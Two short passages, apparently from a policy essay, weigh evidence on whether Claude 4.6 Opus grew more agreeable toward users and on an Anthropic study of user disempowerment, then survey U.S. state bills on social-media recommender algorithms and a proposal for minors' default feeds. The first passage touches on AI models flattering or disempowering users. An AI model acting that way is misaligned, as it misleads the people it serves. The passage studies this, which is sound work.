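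The evidence on Anthropic's practice is also mixed. Claude 4.6 Opus hardly became more agreeable in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test of user profiles, but the test does not show that the constitution was the reason. The Anthropic-led study of disempowerment is less favourable, but it used conversations from before the 2026 constitution. Outsiders would need to know which signals go into the reward, and how much each one counts, to check either company's aims against its training.

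For feeds, lawmakers have mostly tried to restrict methods instead of prescribing better targets. Moehring and colleagues count more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 35 American states in 2023 and 2024. More than a dozen became law, and opponents challenged many of those in court. Many attempts at regulation would limit algorithms or personalisation, and some treat a chronological feed as the better alternative. The working group would instead require platforms to give minors, by default, a recommender optimised for long-term value. A platform that knew too little about what benefits minors would have to use a non-personalised feed. A chatbot has no equally simple fallback, because it has to choose and word a recommendation even when it ignores everything about the user.
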